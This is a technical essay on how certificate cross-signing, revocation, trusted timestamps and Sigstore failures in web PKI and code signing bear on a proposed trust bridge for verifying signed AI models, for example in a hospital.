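A bridge limits the damage from a stolen key only if verifiers stop accepting the certificate paths that lead to that key. Authorities on the web have cross-certified one another since at least 2004, and some have since lost control of their keys or broken the rules so badly that browser makers banned them. Browsers usually handled these failures, but other software often kept accepting the failed authority through a cross-certificate. Most programs that verify AI models are not browsers, so they could have the same problem.

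### Seven years of web traffic

Hiller and colleagues made the main measurement of cross-certification in practice. Between February 2012 and August 2019, they collected 225 million certificates from more than 300 billion outgoing encrypted connections at several universities and research networks, mostly in North America. They added authorities' certificates from public logs. A browser stops at the first path that works, but the researchers tried to build every possible path. They then tested the paths against root stores, the lists of trusted roots that browser and operating-system makers ship.

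They grouped certificates that share an owner and a key but have different issuers, and found 322 groups among authorities. Of these, 86 included a trusted root and 236 contained only lower authorities. In 194 of the groups, at least one certificate came from a different organisation.

Sixteen groups still had a valid path after a revocation, and seven opened a path between systems that were supposed to be separate. Together they make up about 7% of the groups, if no group is counted twice. The true share may be higher, because Hiller and colleagues found these cases by examining the traffic data by hand, and outsiders often can't tell a forgotten cross-certificate from one its owner keeps on purpose.

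Some of the cases were minor. In November 2016, for example, Actalis retired one of its lower authorities, and the issuers revoked both of the lower authority's certificates. Mozilla's block list included both, but Google's included only one, so Android phones could still accept 13 certificates that Hiller and colleagues had seen in traffic, until the cross-certificate expired two years later.

### DigiNotar's second path

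After the break-in at DigiNotar in 2011, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla withdrew their trust in its root. But another authority, Entrust, had issued a cross-certificate for that root in 2007, and it was valid until August 2013. Software that trusted Entrust could still follow this path:

Entrust's root → DigiNotar's root → anything that DigiNotar had certified

The browser makers knew about the second path. Microsoft blocked the cross-certificate. Google's block list covers both DigiNotar's certificates and the keys in them, so Chrome would have rejected any further cross-certificate for those keys. Mozilla had no general block list until 2015, so it had to build a special mechanism into its software.

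Many programs use a browser maker's root store without its blocking mechanism. Removing DigiNotar's root from the store did not fully protect these programs, because Entrust's root was still there and the cross-certificate still worked. They could have accepted forged certificates for up to two years after the ban. Hiller and colleagues describe this as a risk and don't report any attack that used it.

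Removing the root did not protect such programs. Only the cross-certificate's expiry date did. If Entrust had issued cross-certificates for 90 days at a time and stopped renewing them after the break-in, the path would have expired within three months. Hiller and colleagues recommend short validity periods for this reason, but the cross-certificates they studied typically lasted from several years to several decades.

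A cross-certificate can also have the wrong expiry date. In *Sectigo*, an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the certificate authority Sectigo explains why it switched off an inactive authority's revocation lists too early. In 2007 and 2008, under its former name, Comodo, it had issued cross-certificates with much later expiry dates than it intended, so they were still valid when the lists stopped.

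A hospital could run into DigiNotar's problem with models. Suppose its staff installed root B by hand to check the X-ray model, and the hospital later gained a second path to B through root A and the bridge. When the staff hear that a thief has B's key, they delete root B. The software then uses the second path and keeps accepting forgeries until it receives the bridge's revocation of B's certificate. The staff could avoid this by also blocking B's public key, as Google did with DigiNotar's, if their software allows it.

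### A new cross-certificate after a ban

For WoSign and StartCom, the second path appeared after the ban on their new certificates. WoSign, a Chinese authority, had bought StartCom in 2015 without announcing it in time. It had also backdated certificates to evade a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. Mozilla and Google responded by rejecting certificates with a start date after 21 October 2016 on any path that ended in a WoSign or StartCom root.

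In April 2017, StartCom's root certified a new lower authority. The ban covered this authority, so browsers would have rejected its certificates. A few days later, Certinomis, whose own root was widely trusted, issued a cross-certificate for it. There were now two paths to any website that the new authority certified:

- StartCom's root → new authority → website, which browsers rejected;
- Certinomis's root → new authority → website, which they accepted.

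Mozilla and Google blocked the cross-certificate in September 2017. Certinomis revoked it in October, about six months after issuing it, though it would otherwise have been valid until 2027. Hiller and colleagues saw 11 certificates that benefited from it, some of them in a small number of connections. The episode was one of several that led browser makers to stop trusting Certinomis in 2019.

The ban failed because it applied to two particular roots, and the new path didn't lead to either of them. Blocking those roots' keys wouldn't have helped, because neither key was in the new path. The browser makers solved the problem by finding and blocking the cross-certificate, which took them five months.

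AI developers could do better with the limits in the bridge design. Suppose the bridge revokes root B's certificate, and B sets up a new authority, B3, and persuades developer C to certify it. The hospital's software could build this path:

root A → bridge → root C → B3 → release.xray.example

It would reject the signer, because the bridge lets C certify only names under C's own domain. C's own customers would depend on the rule that such a path must pass through the bridge. The members' agreement should also forbid certifying a developer that the bridge has expelled.

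Comodo revoked its cross-certificates for WoSign in early October 2016, around the time of the ban, but Certplus never revoked the three it had issued. Those three would have left an unwanted trust path to WoSign if Microsoft, whose root store included Certplus, had not later restricted and then disabled the Certplus root, either for its own reasons or as a precaution.

A cross-certificate can also outlast the company relationship behind it, as StartCom's sale suggests. Hiller and colleagues found 35 groups affected by a change of ownership. When DigiCert acquired Verizon's certificate business in 2015, it became responsible for cross-certificates that Verizon had issued to the Swiss, Belgian and Portuguese governments. AI companies also buy one another, so a bridge should probably review a member's certificate whenever the member's ownership changes.

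### How the Federal Bridge reached the web

Trust in the US federal system spread to web software without anyone stealing a key or evading a ban. The federal authorities applied to join Mozilla's root store in 2009. Mozilla never admitted them, and the application ended in 2018. But in 2015 two authorities that were already in the store, IdenTrust and VeriSign, issued cross-certificates for the Federal Bridge. The bridge had certified the Federal Common Policy CA, the main federal root, which had certified other authorities in turn. Software that used Mozilla's root store could therefore follow this path:

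IdenTrust's root → IdenTrust's lower authority → Federal Bridge → Federal Common Policy CA → other federal authorities

As a result of a few cross-certificates, programs whose makers had relied on Mozilla to vet authorities would accept a large part of the federal system. Hiller and colleagues argue that IdenTrust and VeriSign should have known better, since people had already raised doubts about the federal authorities in Mozilla's public discussion. VeriSign's cross-certificate expired in July 2016. IdenTrust revoked its own in February 2016, but Mozilla didn't add it to Firefox's block list until November 2017.

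Further down the path, some cross-certificates for the Defense Department's root had name constraints that permitted only US government names. The cross-certificates from IdenTrust and VeriSign seem to have had no such limit. If both had permitted only names under .gov and .mil, web software that enforced the limit would have rejected a federal certificate for a bank's domain. The bridge's levels of assurance probably made no difference, because web software doesn't normally require a certificate policy.

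An AI bridge could extend trust too far in the same way. If a cloud company certified developer C for all its machines without a name constraint, the machines would also accept models from A, B, D and E. The bridge should therefore require C to report any certificate it receives from an organization outside the bridge.

In 2017, QuoVadis limited the Swiss government authority it certified to a list of domains but didn't mark the limit as critical, so some software could ignore it. All 1,039 certificates that Hiller and colleagues saw under that authority were for permitted domains. Baltimore CyberTrust had certified another Swiss government authority without limiting its domains. Of 756 certificates under that one, nine were for domains outside QuoVadis's list, though still Swiss. In both cases, web security depended partly on the Swiss government's restraint, which a thief with a Swiss key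 would have had no reason to show.

### Eight keys that anyone could work out

By 2026, browsers had better defences than those Hiller and colleagues studied. Firefox had added CRLite, a compact way of distributing revocations that was still under development in 2020. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari required certificates to appear in a public log. Authorities also had to explain small lapses in public. In *eMudhra* (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025), the Indian authority eMudhra explained why it had published a new authority certificate two days after the one-week deadline. It also had to explain another late publication, which Google's Chrome staff had noticed in November 2025 (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025).

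eMudhra's main problem was with its keys. On 30 April 2025, the company held a key ceremony, a scripted procedure for creating an authority's keys, to set up eight lower authorities for certifying websites. An authority's secret key is normally a random number d, and its public key is Q = d × G, where G is a published point on a curve. The curve eMudhra used allows about 4 × 10^115 values of d, far too many to try.

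eMudhra's eight values were tiny. Hanno (2026), in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, explains that one of them was the number 4 and that each of the others fitted into a single byte. An attacker would need to compute at most 255 multiples of G and compare them with the public keys printed in the certificates. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reported that this took less than a second. Hanno knows of no earlier case in which outsiders could obtain the complete secret keys of authorities trusted on the web.

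On 17 October 2026, a researcher named Wayne proved the problem to the browser makers by signing a message with each of the eight keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, an attacker could since April 2025 have used any of the keys to impersonate any website. No certificates from the eight authorities appear in the public logs, so an attacker couldn't have deceived browsers that require logging. Much other software doesn't require it, and nobody knows whether attackers exploited that.

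eMudhra (2026) says that it generated the original keys in certified secure hardware and that they were strong. A later step in the ceremony, which wrapped and unwrapped the keys, produced a second, weak set, and the company published certificates for the weak keys by mistake. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes a comment that blames a flaw in the script used that day. Two annual rounds of independent audits didn't reveal the error.

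The US Federal Bridge relies on secure hardware and on applicants proving that they hold the secret key, and an AI bridge would probably rely on both too. Secure hardware doesn't help if the authority certifies the wrong key. Proof of holding the key doesn't help if the key is weak, because eMudhra did hold the weak keys, and so could anyone else.

A direct test of the public keys would have found the problem. In November 2025, Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys, Hanno's tool for finding insecure keys, check for small secret keys. Hanno liked the idea and already had a script that generated keys for values up to 16, including one of eMudhra's. He also had a collection of authorities' certificates to scan, but hadn't yet added the new keys to the tool. A bridge could run such a tool on each applicant's keys in seconds and repeat the test at every renewal.

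An earlier warning came in June 2025, when Sectigo found that the revocation lists of six new eMudhra authorities had invalid signatures, according to the incident report, Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025). At least one of the six, EM DV TLS CA - G3B, was later among the eight with weak keys. eMudhra's filter quarantined Sectigo's first email, and eMudhra replaced the lists after a second one. It concluded that its staff had signed the lists with the wrong keys.

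If the ceremony left two sets of keys, someone may have signed the revocation lists with the strong ones, which wouldn't match the published certificates. eMudhra hasn't confirmed this connection, though the record of the 2026 incident links to the earlier incident. A bridge operator that receives an invalid revocation list from a member should at least ask to see how the member made and stored its keys.

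### Closing the paths

Sectigo had issued cross-certificates for the affected authorities, so the weak keys had a second path to a trusted root. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the main record of the incident, includes a separate proof for these cross-certificates. The file's name contains "aaa", which suggests that the path led to Sectigo's old root, AAA Certificate Services. A program could therefore drop eMudhra's root and still accept a forgery:

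Sectigo's root → eMudhra's lower authority → forged certificate

DigiNotar had left a certification path with the same structure 15 years earlier. This time the browser makers quickly blocked both paths. Google blocked the public keys themselves, which covered every certificate for those keys (*Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026). Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59 (Jackson, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*). eMudhra revoked them the next day.

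For other software, the speed of the response depended on how it gets its list of roots:

| Software | Fix | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | 17 October | The browser fetched a new block list |
| Apple devices | 19 October | Apple distributed the revocations |
| Microsoft platforms | 20 October | Microsoft distributed the revocations |
| Python programs that use certifi | Version 2026.10.19 | Someone had to update the package |
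| Node.js | Versions 22.23.4, 24.22.1 and 26.12.1 | Someone had to update Node.js |
| Programs written in Go | Go 1.27.3 or 1.26.10 | The developer had to rebuild the program |
| Rust programs that use webpki-roots | Version 1.0.10 | The developer had to rebuild the program |

Rebuilding takes longest because the code or the list of roots is built into the program. A hospital with a verifier written in Go can't fix it by updating the operating system. The verifier's developer has to build a new version, and the hospital has to install it. When the incident website published its list, fixes for the operating system FreeBSD and for Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, were still pending.

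The delays fit a 2020 finding by Hiller and colleagues that a typical Unix program has no easy way to learn which authorities a browser maker has blocked. Programs on Apple's systems had the same problem. Windows programs could get some of the information, but only through Windows's own functions. Go and Java had their own procedures for checking certificates, and these also missed the block lists.

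Jackson's advice to root store maintainers depended on their software. If it reliably checked for revocation and rejected certificates when it couldn't get an answer, they didn't need to do anything. If it could block particular authorities, they should block the eight and distribute the update at once. Otherwise, they should consider removing the roots that led to those eight.

Removing a root also affects genuine certificates. Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the store it shares with other software, knowing that this software would no longer be able to reach some servers. About 30,800 genuine certificates under that root, all from one group of customers in the United States, needed replacing, although none came from the weak keys. Also removing Sectigo's old root would presumably have disrupted many more websites, so software that couldn't block individual authorities couldn't close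 the second path without that disruption.

On 22 October, eMudhra said it would stop selling website certificates worldwide. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) describes eMudhra as one of the only Indian root authorities that major browsers trusted. The company hired KPMG to review the incident and promised a full analysis of the cause. Meanwhile, it moved the American customers to certificates under another of its roots, G1, until they could change supplier.

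By early November, browser makers had decided to phase out G1 too. eMudhra announced that Chrome and Firefox would reject certificates issued under G1 after 16 November, and that Apple would remove G1 on 30 November. Chrome and Firefox base the cut-off on the time a public log records for each certificate, so eMudhra couldn't evade it by backdating certificates, the way WoSign had evaded the SHA-1 rule.

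### What this means for model verifiers

A model verifier is less protected than most of the software in the table. The hospital supplies the root certificate, so no browser maker is responsible for that root or sends out a block list when something goes wrong. An AI bridge would have to do this instead, perhaps by publishing a signed list of blocked keys alongside its revocation lists. Verifiers could refuse to load new models when their copy of the blocked-key list was more than a few days old.

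Faster blocking helps only after someone notices the problem, and eMudhra's weak keys went unnoticed for 535 days. Take the five developers with 1,000 verifiers each, where verifiers need 30 days to replace a root by hand or 2 days to act on a revocation. If a thief had root B's key for 535 days before anyone noticed, the exposure would be:

- with five installed roots, 5,000 × 565 = 2,825,000 pair-days;
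- with the bridge, 1,000 × 565 + 4,000 × 537 = 2,713,000 pair-days.

The bridge reduces exposure by about 75% if the developers notice the theft at once, but by only 4% in this case. Short-lived cross-certificates alone would do little to change this. With a 90-day limit, the bridge would have renewed B's certificate five times before anyone noticed the theft. Name constraints don't depend on anyone noticing. If Sectigo had limited eMudhra's authorities to their customers' domains, software that enforced the limit would have rejected forgeries for other websites on that path from the first day.

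### What cross-certification has made possible

Hiller and colleagues also found many cases in which cross-certification worked as intended. In 57 groups, it let a new authority operate before browser makers had accepted its root. The best known of these authorities is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that began issuing free, automated website certificates in 2015. Its root wasn't yet in the root stores, so IdenTrust cross-certified its lower authorities.

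Let's Encrypt relied on cross-certification by IdenTrust for more than five years. By 2019, the IdenTrust root involved could validate about 8.5 million certificates in the study, or 36% of the valid ones. When Amazon created a root in 2015, an older authority certified it immediately, but Mozilla and Google did not include the root until 2017, and Apple did not until 2018. A bridge could spare a new AI developer a similar wait.

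Cross-certificates also help authorities replace old keys and algorithms. When the web moved from SHA-1 to SHA-256, some authorities kept one path for old software and added another for new software. Sectigo uses its older roots to certify its new ones, so that systems that don't have the new roots installed will still accept them. An AI developer could do the same, which would give hospitals with offline servers time to update.

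A second path can also keep a service running after a root is removed. In 2012, a Japanese authority cross-certified the lower authorities of several organisations, including KAGOYA JAPAN. When browser makers later removed the original root because its key was too short, the organisations' certificates kept working through the new path. DigiNotar's certificates survived the removal of its root in the same way, and software can't determine from the certificates whether people wanted them to keep working.

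Hiller and colleagues therefore want authorities to disclose and explain any cross-certificate that stays valid after a related revocation. An AI bridge could require this of its members and publish the disclosures. With five developers, the list would be short enough for someone to read before deciding which keys to block.

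## Withdrawing trust from signatures already made

Blocking a stolen key stops the thief's forgeries, but it can also block every genuine model the developer signed with that key. Websites largely avoid this problem because a browser checks a site's certificate while connecting, and nobody needs the old certificate once the site has a new one. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects websites to automate the replacement because nobody wants to do it by hand every month.

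A hospital may need to check a model's signature two years after the developer made it, when the certificate has expired and the developer uses a different key. If a thief had the old key for part of that time, the hospital needs a way to tell which signatures made with it are the developer's.

### A theft in June

Suppose an authority certifies the X-ray developer's signing key on 1 March, for one year. Then:

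- On 10 March, the developer signs and releases the X-ray model.
- On 5 June, a thief copies the signing key.
- On 20 July, the thief signs an altered model.
- On 5 August, the developer, which hasn't noticed the theft, signs a genuine update.
- On 15 September, the developer discovers the theft and the authority revokes the certificate.

The authority chooses the date from which the revocation takes effect, and this can be earlier than the day it publishes the revocation. What the hospital still accepts depends on that date and on whether its software can tell when each signature came into existence:

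| Revocation dated | With trusted timestamps | Without them, if the software believes the signer's own date | Without them, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March (certificate issued) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 June (theft) | March release | March release and any backdated forgery | Nothing |
| 15 September (discovery) | March release, July forgery, August update | March release, July forgery, August update | Nothing |

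If signatures are timestamped, revoking the key from the June date works best, though the developer has to re-sign its August update with a new key. Revoking from the September date blocks only what the thief signs later, so the July forgery stays valid. Revoking from the March date is safe, but it invalidates the genuine release as well as the forgery.

Without timestamps, the June date doesn't help much. The developer can write a date into its signature, but the thief can also write 12 April on a forgery made in July. Cautious software therefore rejects every signature made under a revoked certificate, whatever date the authority picks.

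The developer may not know when the theft happened. If its access records begin on 1 July, it can't rule out a theft in April. The safe cutoff is then the last day it is sure nobody else had the key, but this also withdraws trust from the signatures on every genuine release after that day.

The authority also has to put the date where verifiers look for it. The 2008 internet certificate standard has an optional field for the date of a suspected theft, and it advises authorities not to backdate the main revocation date, but authorities do backdate the main date for Windows programs. A bridge would need a single convention, because software that reads only the main date would accept the July forgery if the authority had put 5 June in the optional field.

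### How a trusted timestamp works

Adams (2001), in *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, sets out the usual standard, better known by its number, RFC 3161. A timestamping authority, which is separate from the developer, provides what Adams calls a "proof-of-existence" for a piece of data at a given moment. For a signed model, it works like this:

1. The developer signs the manifest and sends a hash of the signature to the timestamping authority.
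2. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together with its own key.
3. The developer stores the result with the signature.
4. The hospital's software checks the authority's signature. It then tests the developer's certificate against the time in the timestamp instead of today's date.

The timestamping authority confirms only that the signature existed by a certain time, without receiving the model or judging whether the signature is legitimate. A developer that forgot to timestamp its March release could therefore still do so in May, before the theft. In September it would be too late, because by then the thief could have made the signature.

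A thief can use the timestamping service too. *Certified Malware*, a 2017 study of malicious Windows programs by Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, found that most of the correctly signed ones carried trusted timestamps. The timestamp on the July forgery correctly gives a July date, and it keeps the forgery valid after the certificate expires.

This weakens one of the bridge design's protections. If verifiers test the whole path against the timestamp, a 90-day cross-certificate limits how long a thief can make new forgeries, but forgeries from those 90 days stay valid until someone revokes a certificate in the path and sets the revocation date early enough to cover them.

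Someone who stole both the developer's key and the timestamping authority's key could backdate forgeries to March, so the developer shouldn't run its own timestamping service. Members of a bridge could also require timestamps from two unrelated authorities, so that a thief would need three keys to backdate anything.

### What happened on Windows

Windows has combined certificates with trusted timestamps for many years, so it has the longest record of how well authorities revoke signing certificates.

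For the 2017 study, Kim and colleagues examined antivirus reports on about 1.05 million malicious files that carried some kind of signature. They found 189 malicious programs with correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Authorities had revoked only 27 of these certificates. For seven of the 27, the revocation date was later than the timestamp on the malicious program, so the program's signature stayed valid, just as the July forgery does when the revocation date is in September.

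The researchers concluded that 72 of the 111 certificates belonged to genuine publishers whose keys had been compromised. Eight publishers confirmed that they had used the certificates to sign their own software, and five of them hadn't known about the abuse. One thought its key might have been stolen because all its developers had access to the machines that stored it.

The study also describes how a well-chosen revocation date can still invalidate genuine programs. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, carried a valid signature from the hardware company Realtek, which had signed genuine programs with the same certificate before and after the worm was signed. The authority dated the revocation to the day of the worm's signature, which invalidated the worm and all the genuine programs that Realtek had signed after that day.

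Revocation lists give the date from which a revocation applies, but not the day it first appeared, so a list alone doesn't show how long users were exposed. To measure this, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, downloaded 215 lists every day from April to September 2017. They saw 2,617 certificates appear on the lists. For 254 of these, they found malicious programs and could work out when antivirus companies had first detected one.

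Authorities took a median of 38 days after that detection to publish the revocation, with an average of 171 days and a maximum of 1,553. Industry rules gave them seven days from the time someone alerted them, although they may not have heard about some of the programs straight away. The figures leave out certificates that authorities never revoked, so users' actual exposure was worse.

The revocation dates were also a problem. In a larger collection of 5,410 revoked certificates, authorities had dated 83% of the revocations later than the certificate's issue date. For 132 certificates, the revocation date was later than the expiry date, so the revocation had no effect on any program with a proper timestamp. The researchers then compared revocation dates with the signing times of known malicious programs. Their main text reports 45 certificates whose revocation dates were too late, which left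 the signatures on 250 malicious programs valid, while their summary table gives 62 certificates and 402 programs. The largest error was 1,019 days.

More recent evidence comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. They collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them signed after 2017. In the table, both rows count only certificates that had signed malicious programs:

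| Study | Certificates | Revoked | Revocation date too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | 111 | 27 (24%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | 11,797 | 2,072 (18%) | 322 of 1,354 checked (24%) |

The 2017 sample was small, so the lower share of revocations in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that authorities have become worse at revoking. The share of late dates has hardly changed, even though authorities now often take the cautious option of backdating a revocation to the day the certificate was issued or earlier, as they did for 70% of the 1,354 revocations.

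Zhao and colleagues also found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files after the theft, so some publishers probably keep using a key that a thief also has, as the X-ray developer did in August. Malicious programs signed with stolen keys went undetected for an average of 66 days, compared with 57 days for the July forgery.

### Signing the old models again

A model developer can avoid part of this dilemma because OMS keeps the signature in a separate file. A Windows program contains its signature, so a publisher that re-signs it has to distribute the whole program again. The X-ray developer could ask the authority to date the revocation to 1 March, and could then sign its old manifests with a new key and publish the new bundles. The hospital would download a small file instead of the full model.

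To sign its manifests again, the developer needs a reliable record of which ones it originally signed, or it might sign the thief's manifest by mistake. It should keep the record away from the signing system, because an intruder there could add an entry. Someone would also have to take the new bundles to hospitals with offline servers. But for most model developers, revoking the certificate from its date of issue and signing again is probably safer than trying to guess the date of the theft.

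### Certificates that nobody can revoke

Timestamps let signatures stay valid after their certificates expire, so authorities must be able to revoke expired certificates. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities often can't. By default, Windows accepts a revocation list only if it is signed with the key of the authority certificate that issued the signing certificate. Once that authority certificate expires, its operator may have to destroy the key, as a European standard requires. After that, nobody can produce a list that Windows will accept.

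Zhao and colleagues call the affected certificates "ghost certificates". Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789, or 39%, were ghost certificates. Most were issued by authorities whose own certificates had expired, and 411 came from authorities that had closed. A large certificate authority confirmed that it couldn't revoke one of the certificates the researchers had reported.

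Suppose that the certificate of B1, the X-ray developer's release authority, expires after three years, and B then destroys B1's key. In the fourth year, the developer discovers that a thief signed forgeries in the second year. B1 can no longer revoke the signer's certificate, so any verifier that accepts the forgeries' timestamps will continue to treat them as valid.

Root B could revoke B1 itself, with a date early enough to cover the forgeries, but this would also reject the genuine releases that B1's other signers made after that date. Each member could avoid the problem by signing its revocation lists with a separate key, as the bridge could, and maintaining that key for as long as anyone relies on old signatures. Zhao and colleagues recommend something similar for Windows.

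### Signing with a key that lasts ten minutes

Sigstore's answer is to leave the thief no key to steal. A developer that signs a model with its default method goes through these steps:

1. An employee or an automated training job logs in through a service such as Google or GitHub and receives a token, a short digital proof of the login.
2. The signing software generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
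3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the login's identity to the public key for about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and discards the signing key.
5. The software obtains evidence of the time. This can be a trusted timestamp or an entry in Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

The certificate has expired by the time the hospital checks the model, so the software uses the timestamp or the log entry to confirm that the signature already existed during the ten minutes.

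In the timeline, the thief would have found no key to copy in June and would have needed a login token instead. A stolen token can normally be used to get one certificate, which is valid for ten minutes, though the thief could sign many models in that time. To sign more the next day, the thief would need another token.

If the thief signed a model during the ten minutes a certificate was valid, that signature will keep passing verification for years. The developer has to find the forgery and tell verifiers to reject it. If the developer can't tell which signatures are forged, it has to reject every signature made under that login since June, including the one on the August update.

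### What a public log can reveal

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but can't delete from without leaving evidence. Sigstore stores the signature and the certificate in one. The developer can search the log for its name and compare the entries with its list of releases. An entry on 20 July that doesn't match any release is a sign of theft.

Even with this monitoring, a dishonest employee can sign a new model as the company's own, and hospitals will accept it until someone at the company notices the log entry and acts on it. Sigstore therefore overstates what a log does when it says that monitoring prevents this.

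Still, early notice could make a large difference. In the bridge with 5,000 verifiers, a thief with B's release signing key can forge one name to all of them. If verifiers take two days to act on a revocation, and we count from the day of the forgery, the exposure is:

- 5,000 × (57 + 2) = 295,000 pair-days if the developer discovers the theft in September;
- 5,000 × (1 + 2) = 15,000 pair-days if it checks the log every day.

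The second figure holds only if the thief has to use the log. If the hospital's software accepts models without a log entry, the thief can leave the forgery out, and the developer won't find it by checking the log every day. Developers that sign with ordinary certificates would need a similar rule requiring log entries, since an ordinary certificate authority doesn't log their signatures automatically. Kim and colleagues proposed a log for Windows signatures in 2017 and 2018, partly because it would help authorities choose the right revocation date.

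The software must also check that the log entry is for the model it is verifying. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficient verification of data authenticity in Cosign* (2026) describes a flaw in Cosign, a tool for checking Sigstore signatures. In some configurations, Cosign could accept an invalid bundle that included a valid log entry for something else. A developer searching the log would then have found no entry for the forgery.

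A log doesn't help much against a thief who imitates the developer's routine. If the developer's automated system signs several test versions a day, one extra entry may not stand out. The developer needs a separate record of what it intended to sign, the same record it would need to re-sign old models.

### Two acceptable parts that failed together

Sigstore's method depends on each certificate becoming useless for new signatures after ten minutes. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard disclosed a flaw that broke this limit and let someone with a single stolen token sign new files indefinitely.

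The flaw came from two design choices combined. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key that ordinary key-generation software would never produce. With this key, one fixed signature passes the check for every message. Someone who registers such a key mainly undermines their own signatures, so accepting it may seem harmless.

The other choice concerned timestamps. A timestamp proves that a signature existed at a certain time. This is normally enough to show that a manifest had been signed by then, because a signature fits only one message. If the signature existed in March, the developer must have signed that manifest by March.

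A signature made with the degenerate key is valid for any manifest. A thief could use a stolen token to obtain a certificate for this key and get the signature timestamped within the ten minutes. Years later, the same signature and timestamp would still pass the check on a model that did not exist when the certificate expired. The timestamp would be genuine, but it would not show when the thief chose the model. Time evidence that also covered the manifest's hash would have prevented this.

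Chainguard found the flaw with an automated system that uses AI models to test software while it runs. The company argues that tools that examine one project at a time miss such problems, since neither part was broken on its own. It reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day (official advisory GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f).

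Both the certificate authority and the verifiers need the fix. If only Fulcio rejected degenerate keys, thieves couldn't get new certificates for them, but any certificates they already had would still work on old verifiers. The model-signing library is built on the Python version of Sigstore, so a hospital that uses it should make sure it has the corrected release. As with eMudhra's flaw, an authority certified a public key that a simple test would have rejected.

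### When the verifier can't check

Even a correctly dated revocation has no effect on a verifier that never receives it. An offline server can still confirm when a developer signed a model if the developer uploads the certificate and a proof of the log entry with it, as Sigstore recommends. But that proof can't include a revocation issued later.

Other verifiers are online but proceed when a revocation check can't be completed. Under the industry's rules, a Windows program counts as unsigned if its revocation status can't be checked. But Kim and colleagues found that Windows usually let such programs run unless it detected an explicit revocation. They tested programs whose certificates gave no address for a revocation list, and Windows 7 and 10 displayed them as normal, trusted software.

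This made small failures by authorities more serious. During the study, 13 revocation lists were never available. The web domain for one list had lapsed and was for sale, so a buyer could have controlled what verifiers found there. For 19 certificates, the authority's list showed them as revoked while its online service reported them as valid. Windows checked the online service first and didn't consult the list.

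If the thief can block the hospital's connection to the revocation lists, software that loads models without being able to check the lists will accept the July forgery until the connection is restored. Software that refuses to load models in that situation is safer, but an ordinary network fault can then keep the hospital from loading a genuine X-ray model.

The Update Framework, a system for protecting software downloads, can limit both risks. One of its keys signs only short-lived statements that the current information is up to date (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). If an attacker keeps serving old information, the last statement eventually expires and the software detects this.

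The bridge could sign a similar statement for its revocation lists every day and make it valid for seven days. The hospital could then keep loading new models during a network fault of several days, while a thief who blocked the connection would have at most a week before the software refused to load them. Staff could bring the latest lists and statement to an offline server once a week. The key for these statements would have to be online, but someone who stole it could only make old lists look current, not sign a model or certify a developer.

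Verifiers can also have a list of blocked keys built into their code, which works even offline. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) describes the list the Go team added after the eMudhra incident. Each addition requires rebuilding the program, so such a list suits a stolen authority key better than the far more numerous keys of individual signers.

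## Why withdrawing a signature does not withdraw the weights

Suppose notice of the X-ray developer's stolen key reaches every verifier within an hour of the theft's discovery. The forged model is still on the disk of everyone who downloaded it, and it runs as well as before. Revocation makes software stop trusting a signature, but it doesn't delete the weights or any models built from them.

### Copies that nobody checks

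A browser can reject a website's revoked certificate on the next visit, but nobody needs a certificate to run a model. NVIDIA notes that the OMS signature is a separate file, so someone can copy the weights to a new server without it and run the model there even after the signature is revoked.

Suppose 1,000 organisations downloaded the forged X-ray model, and that 600 of them check the signature whenever they load the model, 300 checked it only after the download, and 100 never checked it. Once the revocation reaches them, the 600 will reject the forgery the next time they load it. The other 400 will keep using it until somebody contacts them.

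Even the 600 may be slow, because a server that loaded the forgery in July and hasn't restarted is still running it in September. The hospital's software could avoid this by checking the certificates of running models every day, which takes very little computation because it doesn't require hashing the weights again.

The hospital doesn't want to run a forgery, so it mostly needs a habit of checking for revoked signatures, and software that checks regularly will stop it from running one. Revocation can't stop someone who wants to run the model regardless of its signature, such as a thief who has stolen the weights.

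Revocation also does not undo the readings the forgery has already produced. If the hospital used it for 57 days, staff have to find the patients whose tumours it may have missed. CoSAI warns that failures in AI systems are often subtle, so the bad readings probably won't stand out. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that a server sign each output together with the time and the hashes of the input and the weights. With such records, the hospital could list every X-ray the forgery had processed. If the hospital runs the model on its own servers, an ordinary log of which version produced each reading would probably be enough.

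### How long a replacement takes

The size of the weights looks like another obstacle. A model of S bytes takes 8S/R seconds to download over a connection of R bits per second. A terabyte at 1 Gbit/s takes 8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The smallest model in the table is a typical 7-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 15 GB according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

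| Model size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GB | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 131 GB | 2.9 hours | 18 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

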